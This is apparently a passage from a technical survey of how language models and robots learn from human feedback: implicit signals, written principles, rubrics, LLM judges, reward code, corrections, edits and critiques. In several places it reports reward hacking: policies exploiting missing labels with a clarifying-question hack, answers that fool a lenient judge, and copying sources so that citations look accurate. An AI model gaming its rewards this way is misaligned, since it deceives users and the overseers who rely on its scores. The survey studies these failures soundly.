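Both hacks exploited missing labels. Training made ordinary failures less likely but did not discourage the unlabelled behaviour, which took their place. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that each hack works like a bug report. This is plausible for broken tool calls, which users would soon notice. But a clarifying question can seem polite, and Cursor caught that hack by monitoring the model's behaviour.

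### Mouse and eye movements

Chang and colleagues looked for a signal that users give unintentionally. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to question language models about unfamiliar topics. Every tenth of a second, their website recorded the mouse's position and a webcam-based estimate of where the person was looking. In 695 cases, the person saw two answers side by side and chose the better one.

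Predictions of these choices from the text alone were about 55% accurate, little better than guessing. With mouse and eye movements, accuracy rose to 64%. People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. The mouse was the more useful signal, since accuracy was 63% without the eye data and 61% without the mouse data. People have to scroll through long answers, so the mouse roughly follows their eyes.

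The gain may be smaller than it looks. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful measurements using all their data, including the parts they later used for testing. When they used every measurement, accuracy was 61%. They also used a different kind of model for the movements than for the text.

They then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models with a variant of DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results from 1 to 10. Preferences predicted from text improved the average score by 0.12 points over supervised fine-tuning, and preferences predicted with the mouse data improved it by 0.35. Adding eye movements reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam tracking is noisy.

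This kind of reward model can't score an answer until someone has read it, so each round of training needs new readers. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results may encourage companies to track people's movements without consent.

### Learning every night from users' reactions

Most of these experiments measure one round of training, but a model that keeps learning from its users can also learn from its own earlier mistakes. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) simulated up to a year of daily updates. Each day, a model with 600 million parameters attempted 30 purchases in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and a simulated user reacted in words. A judge chose which attempts to learn from, and the model trained on them that night.

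The model's score started at about 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome, the score reached 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, the score averaged 55 after one week but 27 after two weeks. The score still declined when the model could also read the user's reaction. In five runs of that kind, each a year long, the average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

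Kongsilp then used a separate model, kept fixed during the run, to judge attempts from users' reactions. Users' written follow-ups contain more than a yes or no, but the judge used them only to decide which attempts counted as successes. One version counted users politely giving up as approval. When the model being trained had bought nothing and the user left with "thank you so much for trying to help me", the judge gave the attempt top marks. Three of five runs collapsed after the first night.

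The next version first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%. After two weeks, four of five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the 63 of runs trained on true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after learning from a single failure on the first night. By day 60 the other four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs trained on true outcomes, but Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline. Some earlier runs had even fewer lessons and kept their gains for two weeks.

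The task partly explains these sharp rises and falls. Nearly all the improvement came from learning to complete a purchase, which the model did on 19% of test tasks at first and 99% after training on true outcomes. The model hardly got better at choosing products. A larger model learning a subtler skill might not collapse so easily.

In another experiment, the model handled customer service, and the simulated customers couldn't see the database that showed whether it had done what they asked. They often thanked it sincerely when it had failed. The judge read their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 23% to 4%. Training only on true successes also lowered the rate, to 13%. About three-quarters of those successes came from airline bookings, where the model already did best,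 and its performance on other tasks got worse.

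## Turning written goals and comments into rewards

A click or a comparison is only indirect evidence of what a person wants. People can often write down what they want instead, as a principle, a list of criteria, a description of the task, or a comment on a finished attempt. Reinforcement learning still needs numbers, and researchers have four main ways to convert the text into them.

| Method | Starting text | What produces the numbers | What gets a number |
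|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | A general principle | A language model that compares or scores answers | The whole answer |
| Rubric | A list of criteria for one question | A language model that checks the criteria | The whole answer |
| Reward code | A description of the task | A program that a language model wrote | Every step |
| Comments on parts | A critique of one answer | A model that marks good and bad passages | Each token |

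### Judging answers against a written principle

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to be harmless without human labels for harm. They wrote 16 principles, one of which was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The assistant wrote two answers, A and B, to each harmful request. A language model then read the request, both answers and one principle drawn at random, and chose between the answers. Its probabilities for A and B became the label, for example 70% for A.

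This produced 182,831 comparisons. Bai and colleagues added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both sets, and then used reinforcement learning as usual.

Using the judge's probabilities as labels worked much better than rounding them to 0 or 1. When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it chose more accurately, but its probabilities moved close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning usually stated which answer was better. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme answers.

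Crowdworkers rated the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method, because workers in this test were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, whereas the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

With too much training, the assistant became harsh, or told people "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in reply to most harmful requests. Bai and colleagues rewrote the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve, though the team did not measure this. Making the same change with human labels would have required new judgements.

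Some later methods leave out the reward model and have a judge score each new answer during training, often from 1 to 10. An overall score is still vague, since a 6 could reflect a factual error or a poor layout.

### Rubrics

A *rubric* splits the goal into items that a judge can check separately. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong language model read each medical or scientific question with a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 items. Each item was essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood, the items included using the right formula, recommending a safe first dose, and explaining why that dose is only part of the calculated amount.

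The judge gives item $j$ a mark $c_j$ of 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here is a rubric for the database repair, with two attempts.

| Item | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses a backup from before the fault | 5 | No | Yes |
| Saves the current files first | 5 | Yes | No |
| Restarts the service | 3 | Yes | Yes |
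| Explains the repair to the owner | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 10/15 = 0.67 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

Attempt A leaves the database corrupted. Attempt B repairs it but would have lost the current files if anything had gone wrong. Both get 0.67, as does an attempt that satisfies the two heavy items and neither of the light ones. If a GRPO group contains only attempts like these, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, even though the judge has recorded what each attempt got wrong. If other attempts bring the group's average to 0.5, each of these has an advantage of 0.17, so training makes A's bad backup more likely along with its good steps. Giving 0 to any attempt that fails a heavy item would stop this, but A and B would still tie.

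Gunjal and colleagues got their best results by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, instead of using the sum. Compared with using a judge that had no rubric, this improved the trained model's score, in relative terms, by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

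| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Trained model's score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone provides about two-thirds of the 12-point gain, so much of the benefit comes from giving the judge expert knowledge in any form. In the main comparison, GPT-4o mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so the trained model may partly have learned to write answers that this judge scores highly. GPQA-Diamond largely avoids this problem because its questions have fixed correct answers, and the gain there was smaller. Removing the importance labels made little difference, raising the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only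 the essential items lowered it to 34.9%.

Rubrics can also supplement pass/fail checks. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions worked better than using either alone.

### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric can miss facts that its writer didn't know and bad habits that the policy picks up later. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) addressed this for an agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. Before training, a language model searched for material on each question and wrote permanent rubric items. At every training step, it also read the policy's latest answers and added items that rewarded useful facts found in them or penalised bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to make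 the citations look accurate.

To keep the list short, the trainer dropped any added item on which all the answers scored the same and kept those with the widest spread of scores. This can remove an important item that every answer fails, but keeping it would not train the policy to satisfy it, because GRPO learns only from differences between the answers' scores.

The agent's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 after supervised fine-tuning to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Deep Research, a far more expensive system at the time, scored 64.9. The changing rubric items account for at most 2 points of the gain. Searching before writing the rubrics also helped. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the score started at 54.7 and reached 54.8 with one general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with rubrics written without searching, and 56.7 with rubrics written after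 a search. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher training reward did not always lead to a higher benchmark score.

### How closely judges match people

On factual items, judges come fairly close to human markers. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two people marked 200 rubric items on answers to Brazilian university entrance exams and agreed on 94.5% of them. The judge agreed with one person on 89.5% and with the other on 87%. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a newer judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 items about agents that operate computers. But if a judge is right on 90% of items and its errors are independent, it would mark all eight items of a rubric correctly on only 43% of answers.

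LLM judges agree less with people on matters of taste. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five judges with three people on the same questions about culture. The judges agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with one another on the quality of the work, but only 58% and 66% as much on two more subjective rubrics.

The direction of a judge's errors also matters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested judges on essay traits such as grammar and cohesion, and at least 97% of each judge's errors were too harsh. If a judge takes the same amount off every answer, GRPO removes the error when it subtracts the group's average. Being lenient only on some answers does more damage. In examples from *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a judge over-marked students' math solutions that looked plausible or ended correctly, even in two cases where it had identified the key error.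 Training on such scores would reward convincing mistakes, and a policy can learn to produce answers that its judge misgrades.

Adding judges may not reveal these errors. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes an attempt to clarify rubrics without human labels that made the judges agree more with one another but no more with people. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a similar case in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Developers who use rubrics as rewards therefore need some human scores to check them against.

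### Reward functions written as code

A judge has to read every attempt, which is slow for a simulated robot that takes millions of steps. A language model can instead write a reward function once, as a short program that calculates a reward at each step from quantities such as position and speed.

In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, and asked for 16 reward functions. They trained an agent on each and measured how well it did the task. GPT-4 then read a report on the best one, which listed the value of each reward term at different points during training, and wrote 16 new versions. If a term had hardly changed, for example, GPT-4 could rescale, rewrite or remove it. After five rounds, they kept the best function found.

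On 29 simulated tasks, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts 83% of the time. They also helped train a simulated hand to spin a pen. Eureka had the advantage of trying up to 400 reward functions per task and picking the one with the highest task score, while the human rewards had the advantage of training settings tuned for them. Eureka needs that task score before it starts. It adds a reward for intermediate progress, so the agent no longer has to learn from success or failure alone.

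In Text2Reward, another early method, people can watch the trained agent and suggest changes to the reward code. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CARD, which aims to reduce both human work and repeated training. CARD trains an agent once and saves its successful and failed attempts. Each revised reward function must score the successes above the failures before CARD uses it for training. If the function fails this test, CARD gives the attempts to the language model, which revises the function again.

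CARD compares attempts by their average reward per step, because successful attempts often end early. A success that earns 3 per step for 50 steps totals 150, while a failure that earns 1 per step for 200 steps totals 200, so comparing totals would rank the failure higher.

Agents trained with CARD did about as well as agents trained on expert rewards, or better, on 10 of 12 robot tasks. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka. On two tasks, a third round of revision made the agent considerably worse. The test covers only behaviour that the agent has already shown, so a reward function can pass and still reward new behaviour that nobody wants.

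Work from 2026 mostly refines this loop. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes running short trials and diagnosing their failures before starting full training. *RF-Agent* (2026) searches a branching tree of reward functions, and *MLREF* (2026) stores useful parts for reuse and applies feedback to each part separately. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) extends the approach beyond robotics, and its language model revises the reward after reading measurements of speed and delay.

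Reward code suits goals that a program can measure. For example, "Put the cup down gently" has to become something like a limit on the cup's speed at contact, which leaves out anything else the person meant by "gently". Tayal and colleagues point out that a more detailed description doesn't help unless it maps precisely onto things the agent can observe and do.

### Comments attached to parts of an answer

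Text has no position or speed from which to compute a reward, but a reviewer can mark the words that are wrong. In fine-grained RLHF, which Wu, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, annotators mark passages that are irrelevant, false or incomplete, and a separate reward model learns each type of error. The policy receives rewards within the answer as well as at the end, and developers can adjust how much each type of error counts by changing the weight on its reward.

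Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Grad*, start from a written critique. GPT-4o critiques an answer, then lists the good and poor passages that the critique supports. A smaller model learns to produce both the critique and the lists. During training, each token $t$ in a good passage gets a reward $\delta_t$ of +1, each token in a poor passage gets −1, and the rest get 0. The basic update is:

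$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

This is the policy gradient with a separate multiplier for each token instead of a single advantage for the whole answer. In practice, PPO also passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens.

The table compares the method with ordinary PPO, which uses one reward per answer, and with a version in which GPT-4o marked passages without writing a critique first.

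| Task and measure | PPO | Text2Grad | Text2Grad without critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: overlap with human-written ones (ROUGE-L) | 26.2 | 29.1 | 27.5 |
| Programming: problems solved at the first attempt | 62.5% | 66.1% | 59.2% |
| General questions: AlpacaEval win rate | 32.4% | 34.7% | 28.6% |

Without critiques, the method did worse than PPO on two of the three tasks. The policy never sees the critiques, so they must help by making the labels more accurate. Labeling more words lowered the overlap score, which dropped to 19.6 when labels covered about 70% of the tokens in the summaries, including many words such as "the" and "of".

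The marks still contain many errors. On general questions, the smaller model found only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o marked as poor, and more than half of the tokens it marked as poor were not among GPT-4o's. It did much better on code, where it found 71% of the poor tokens and was right about 84% of the tokens it marked as poor.

Omissions are harder to handle because missing words have no tokens to penalise. In one of Text2Grad's examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a character's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked as poor are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", which the summary did include. The penalty makes those phrases less likely, but the rewards contain no information about the fear of rejection.

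### What is gained and lost

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that Text2Grad reduces text to "the same order of numerical signals as regular RL". They make the remark in passing, without an experiment to support it, and propose methods that keep the text in training. They are right that the policy receives only numbers, but this is also true when rewards come from judges, rubrics or reward code.

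But the number and position of rewards matter too. In the database repair, most of the reduction in attempts came from knowing where the first error was. Token rewards can preserve most of that benefit, although an ordinary policy gradient would use it less efficiently than the agent in Xu and colleagues' theory. However, if the comment is "Step 3 is wrong, so use the backup from 2 March", token rewards can give the tokens in step 3 −1 but can't convey which backup to use.

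People can also read and change written goals, which is an advantage however much of their content reaches the policy. Anyone can read 16 principles, find one that encourages preachy answers and rewrite it, but nobody can read 182,831 comparisons and say what they reward as a whole. Programmers can read reward code in the same way. A readable goal can still mislead, because the policy trains on the judge's interpretation of the words, which is usually hidden in another model's weights.

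## Corrective examples: demonstrations, edits and interventions

A corrective example shows an agent what it should have done. It may be a demonstration of the whole task, an edit to a draft, or a few seconds in which an operator takes control of a robot. How much the agent learns depends largely on whether the examples cover the situations its own actions lead to.

### Why copying an expert fails

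*Behavioural cloning* is the robotics name for supervised fine-tuning on an expert's demonstrations. The demonstrations cover only situations the expert got into. If a skilled engineer never loads a corrupted backup, recordings of their repairs don't show how to recover from loading one. An agent that does load one has no examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose the agent disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert meets, and each step costs at most 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give this bound on the agent's total cost $J(\pi)$ over $T$ steps, where $J(\pi^*)$ is the expert's cost:

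$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The square is not just pessimism. Suppose an agent has to write the letters A and B in turn. In every demonstration, the last letter and the position in the text predict the next letter equally well. The agent learns to go by the last letter and slips once in 1,000 letters. After a slip, everything it writes is out of step until a second slip happens to put it right. A formula that Ross and colleagues quote gives the expected number of wrong letters:

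$$\frac{T+1}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}$$

A 100-letter text has 4.7 wrong letters on average and a 200-letter text has 17.7, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. If each slip spoiled only one letter, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

### DAgger: asking the expert about the learner's mistakes

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

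1. Train the agent on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the agent act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

In the letter-writing task, the second round will include texts that begin "AA". The expert adds another A, because the third letter should be an A. This contradicts the agent's rule, and with enough such examples the agent learns to choose letters by position. If it still makes a mistake once in 1,000 letters, it now averages 0.1 errors in 100 letters and 0.2 in 200.

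The general bound is:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate a single policy could achieve on the situations from all $N$ rounds, and $N$ must grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The important quantity is $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the database agent has saved the current files, an expert can undo a bad restore in a step or two, so $u$ is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is no better than the one for copying.

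Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. More laps of human driving did not help the copying agent, because the laps were all alike and never showed a recovery. With DAgger, the agent stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the copying agent got stuck against obstacles because its expert always jumped well before reaching them. The agent trained with DAgger learned to get free. In an early use of privileged information, the expert in that game was a planning program that could read the game's internal state, while the agent saw only features of the image.

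### A teacher's answer at every token

For a language model, every token is a new situation, so a rollout of 1,000 tokens would need 1,000 expert answers. Nobody would write those by hand, but a second language model can compute its own next-token probabilities at all 1,000 positions in one pass. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, used this to adapt DAgger. The student writes an answer $y$, and training minimises its average divergence from the teacher $\pi_T$ along the way:

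$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, q_t)\right]$$

Here $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the token at position $t$, given the student's text so far.

The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the students had between 77 million and 800 million. On average, the students improved 2.1 times as much on summaries as with ordinary distillation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic.

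The reverse-KL version from Thinking Machines fits into existing reinforcement learning software, because each token gets its own advantage:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$$

In one example, the student treats a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as pure arithmetic and does not account for the ice melting. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning get large penalties, but the wrong final answer gets almost none because it follows predictably from the earlier reasoning.

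On-policy distillation reportedly needs much less computing than reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. According to Qwen team figures cited by Thinking Machines, reinforcement learning raised a model's AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. In its own test, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise a model's score from 60% to 70% with 9 to 30 times less computing than supervised fine-tuning on more of a teacher's solutions would need. It extrapolated the fine-tuning requirement from a shorter run, and the 30-fold figure includes the computing used to generate the solutions.

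They also trained a model by reinforcement learning and then distilled it into a fresh copy of the starting model, using 50 to 100 times less compute than the reinforcement learning had taken. Only the second model gets this saving, because reinforcement learning first had to find the strategy for that model to copy.

The teacher can also be an older version of the student. After Thinking Machines trained a model on company documents, the model's score on questions about them rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original model brought instruction-following back up to 83%, and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

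### When a better teacher makes the student worse

In *self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model as the student, but its prompt includes extra information that should help it do better, such as an error message or a correct solution. In *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove that a training step towards a better teacher can still lower the student's reward.

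Their counterexample has three possible answers, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. The last two rows below show an idealised step of size 0.1 under each of two losses.

| | Excellent answer (1) | Mediocre answer (0.5) | Bad answer (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 5% | 45% | 50% | 0.275 |
| Teacher | 30% | 5% | 65% | 0.325 |
| Student after a reverse-KL step | 6.3% | 38.6% | 55.2% | 0.256 |
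| Student after a forward cross-entropy step | 7.5% | 41.0% | 51.5% | 0.280 |

The student gives the mediocre answer nine times as often as the teacher. Reverse KL weights each answer by the logarithm of that ratio, so the step mostly lowers the probability of the mediocre answer, and most of that probability goes to the bad one. In general, a reverse-KL step helps only if the answers the student gives more often than the teacher tend to be poor. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages each distribution's divergence from their midpoint, has a similar condition and also fails on this example, though by less.

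The damage here is temporary, because with a fixed teacher and enough steps, reverse KL would bring the student to the teacher's 0.325. In self-distillation, however, the teacher often changes along with the student, so recovery is less certain.

Agrawal and colleagues propose a method called DistIL, which uses *forward cross-entropy*:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t H_t\right], \qquad H_t = -\sum_a \pi_T(a \mid s_t)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

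An idealised step on this loss moves the student's probabilities a fraction of the way towards the teacher's. If the teacher earns more reward on average than the student, the step raises the student's average reward. The proof assumes that the step doesn't change the mix of situations the student meets. Under the same assumption, the KL divergence with the teacher first has the same guarantee, because at any one position it differs from $H_t$ only by a term that the student can't change. Forward cross-entropy can also work from samples of the teacher's writing, without the teacher's probabilities, so the teacher could be a person.

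DistIL's other change concerns blame for early decisions. The student's choices affect which situations it meets later, and the full gradient of the loss includes this effect:

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta H_t + \sum_t \Big(\sum_{\tau > t} H_\tau\Big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The first sum corrects each token at its own position. The second makes a token less likely if it tends to lead to text on which the student and teacher disagree. In practice, DistIL divides the later disagreement by the number of remaining tokens so that it doesn't penalize answers just for being long.

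Agrawal and colleagues use a two-step task to show that leaving out the second sum can produce a worse policy. The agent first picks a, b or c. The student and teacher both give each option a probability of 1/3, and they disagree at the second step only if the agent picked a. Token-by-token training therefore doesn't change the probabilities of the first choice. The full gradient lowers the probability of a to 1/5 and raises that of b, the rewarded choice, to 2/5. If a were the rewarded choice, the same update would make the policy worse. The example proves that the two gradients can lead to different policies, but it doesn't prove that the full gradient is always better.

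The most informative experiment used 738 mathematics problems so hard that a model trained on them with GRPO learned nothing. Every other method had access to correct solutions. The figures are average scores on AIME 2025.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| GRPO | 50.3% | 66.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the solutions | 43.1% | 65.3% |
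| Self-distillation with reverse KL | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| Self-distillation with forward KL | 51.5% | 69.7% |
| DistIL | 55.3% | 71.1% |

Training both models to copy the solutions made them worse, but using the solutions to correct the models' own attempts mostly helped. DistIL and self-distillation with forward KL correct individual tokens in the same way, so DistIL's lead is some evidence that counting later disagreement helps. The lead was smaller on other mathematics tests, and another method sometimes did better. DistIL solved 48.2% of programming problems, compared with 46.7% for reverse-KL self-distillation and 40.5% for GRPO.

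Removing the second sum also lowered scores on questions about materials science. But Thinking Machines tried counting later disagreement against earlier tokens in its own setup and saw no improvement, so whether this helps may depend on the teacher and the loss.

### Taking over from a robot, or telling it what to do

Plain DAgger is awkward for robots because the robot stays in control while the expert labels its actions, even when it may be about to break something. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the operator take control. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes this for a robot that folds clothes. The operator watches, takes over when the robot gets into trouble, steers it back to a workable position and lets go. These takeovers concentrate the new data on the robot's weak points. They become rarer as the robot improves, which shows when more data is no longer worth collecting.

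Some of the recording is the robot's own bad movement, so developers have to choose what to copy. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which pools data from 96 robots, includes a version of HG-DAgger that imitates only stretches in which a person supplied every action. According to *TimelyDAgger* (2026), more of the recording covers the behaviour that needs correcting when the person takes over at the right time. People often react late, so the system in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) keeps the last five seconds in memory and lets the operator choose an earlier point from which to correct the robot.

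Correcting a robot by speaking is easier than taking the controls. In *Yell At Your Robot* (2024), one policy picks short verbal commands and another turns them into movements. If someone says "a bit to the left", those words replace the current command, and the first policy later trains on them as the right command for that situation. On three long two-handed tasks, this gave a 20% higher success rate with no other new supervision. But spoken corrections can only produce movements that the second policy can already make. The robot was still far from perfect when a person corrected its commands live, so the movements themselves caused many of the remaining failures.

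### What an edit reveals

Suppose the database agent drafts a report to the owner, and the reviewer changes "the newest backup" to "the backup from 2 March", cuts a paragraph, and replaces "Dear Sir" with "Hi". These edits show where the problems were and how to fix them. They also suggest that the rest was acceptable, although a reviewer in a hurry may have missed something. If the reviewer had compared two separate drafts instead, these differences would have been mixed with dozens of accidental ones.

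Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit can serve as three kinds of feedback. The edited text is a target for supervised fine-tuning. The two versions form a preference pair for DPO, with the edited one preferred. The number of changed words is a penalty, which could be used to train a reward model. This number loses the most information, since correcting the backup's date changes only a few words and would count for less than cutting the paragraph.

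They tested the first two on summaries and emails. A language model simulated a user with hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting. This user fixed everything in some of the training data and only a random part in the rest. The table shows how much a thorough user then had to edit the trained model's drafts, as a share of their length.

| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
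|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

Partial edits leave flaws in the text, and fine-tuning copies the flaws along with the improvements. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs the edited version only to be better than the original, so partial edits are less of a problem for it. But on summaries with thorough edits, DPO did worse than no training. Misra and colleagues also had to trim the output of models trained with DPO because it tended to be repetitive. Combining the fine-tuning and DPO losses worked far better on summaries but gave no clear gain on emails.

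### Which changes mattered

None of these methods works out why the reviewer made a change. "Hi" may suit only this owner, while the rule about the backup's date applies to every repair. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had a language model guess the preference behind each edit and write a short description of it. For a new document, the agent looked up the descriptions from the most similar earlier documents and followed them, with no change to its weights.

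Across 200 documents with a simulated user, the best versions of the agent reduced editing by 31% on summaries and 73% on emails, compared with 86% and 94% for an agent that knew the true preferences. On summaries, learning a single preference for all documents was worse than learning nothing, so it was equally important for the agent to learn when each preference applied.

The agent's guesses about users' preferences were often partly wrong. For research abstracts, the simulated user's preference was a tweet in simple English with emojis. By round 20, the agent's guess included emojis, but it also wrongly included bullet points, which were still there in round 193. In a small test, three people edited drafts to fit an assigned preference. They left 60% of the agent's drafts unchanged, compared with 77% of drafts written from the true preference.

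Repeated corrections can help show which details matter. When people correct a robot's grip, they may all lower the hand to the same height but approach from different sides. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict both the correction and how consistent people are along each dimension of the movement. The robot then has to stay close to the correction where people agree, but can find its own solution where they vary. The same idea could work for edits, but only with many edits to similar drafts.

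### Limits of the corrector

Corrections take skilled people's time. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (2026) notes that HG-DAgger requires constant attention to each robot. The paper's system instead alerts an expert when the forces on the robot differ from its predictions, so one expert can supervise several robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to make most of the interventions, with a person as backup. This saves labour but makes the robot depend on the second agent's judgement.

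A teacher that gets better results than the student isn't always a useful corrector. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation works only if the student and teacher have compatible ways of thinking and the teacher has abilities that are new to the student.

Thinking Machines cite earlier work in which models trained on a stronger model's answers learned its style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. Training on the student's own text reduces the mismatch between the situations it sees in training and those it meets in use, but the loss still rewards matching the teacher, not being right. Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher would probably have written the same thing, but this also means the student will learn the teacher's confident mistakes.

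DAgger's guarantee is relative to the expert, so it doesn't cover performance beyond the expert's level. AlphaZero could surpass every human player because its reward came from winning. An agent trained only on corrections has no such signal, and once it is as good as its corrector, further corrections may replace its choices with equally good or worse ones.

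## Learning from critiques by revising, conditioning and predicting

A critique is often easier to write than a correction, because a reviewer can say what is wrong without working out how to fix it. Researchers have tried three ways to train a model on the text of critiques without first turning them into scores. The model can revise its answer using the critique and learn to produce the revision directly. It can learn which answers receive which comments, so that a user can ask for an answer that would receive praise. Or it can learn to predict the critique.

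### Rewriting the answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, introduced *imitation learning from language feedback* (ILF), which has three steps:

1. A person comments on the model's answer, and a language model uses the comment to write five new versions.
2. The language model picks the version that best follows the comment.
3. The original model trains to produce the chosen version from the prompt alone, without the first answer or the comment.

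They tested ILF on summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts. For each post, one annotator named the most important flaw in a summary, compared two other summaries, and wrote a summary of their own. The table shows how often judges preferred each model's summaries to the human-written ones.

| Model | Preferred to human summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-trained GPT-3, no further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the first summaries | 27.3% |
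| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
| GPT-3 trained on rewrites (ILF) | 31.3% |
| ILF, plus a reward model that picks the best of 64 | 50.8% |

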